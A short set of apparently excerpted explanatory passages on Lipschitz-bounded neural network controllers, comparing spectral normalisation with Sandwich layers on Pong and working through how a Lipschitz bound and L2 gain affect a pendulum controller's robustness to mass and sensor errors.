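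The method used to enforce the bound also affects how well the network can learn. Spectral normalisation, a common technique, limits each layer separately, and the product of these limits can greatly overstate how sharply the whole network's output can change with its input. On the video game Pong, networks using spectral normalisation never learned to win with bounds of 20 or less. Networks built with the Sandwich layer, a newer design that takes the activation functions into account, could still learn to play well under tight bounds.

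A Lipschitz bound limits the controller's reaction and not the pendulum's motion, so it doesn't guarantee stability. A policy that never moves the motor has Λ = 0. It can also work against robustness to mass. No policy with Λ below 29.4 can balance the 3 kg pendulum, because gravity pulls harder than the motor pushes. (Barbara and colleagues' pendulum differs from this one, so their values of Λ are not comparable.)

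A sensor error acts on the pendulum like an extra torque of at most Λn, and the L2 gain limits the response to that torque, so the response to sensor errors is at most the L2 gain times Λn. For the linear controllers, the L2 gain times Λ is 41 with LQR, 44 at γ = 2 and 130 at γ = 1.1. Compared with LQR, a moderate γ of 2 raises the mass limit by a third and barely increases the bound on the response to sensor errors, but a γ of 1.1, close to the critical level, triples that bound.
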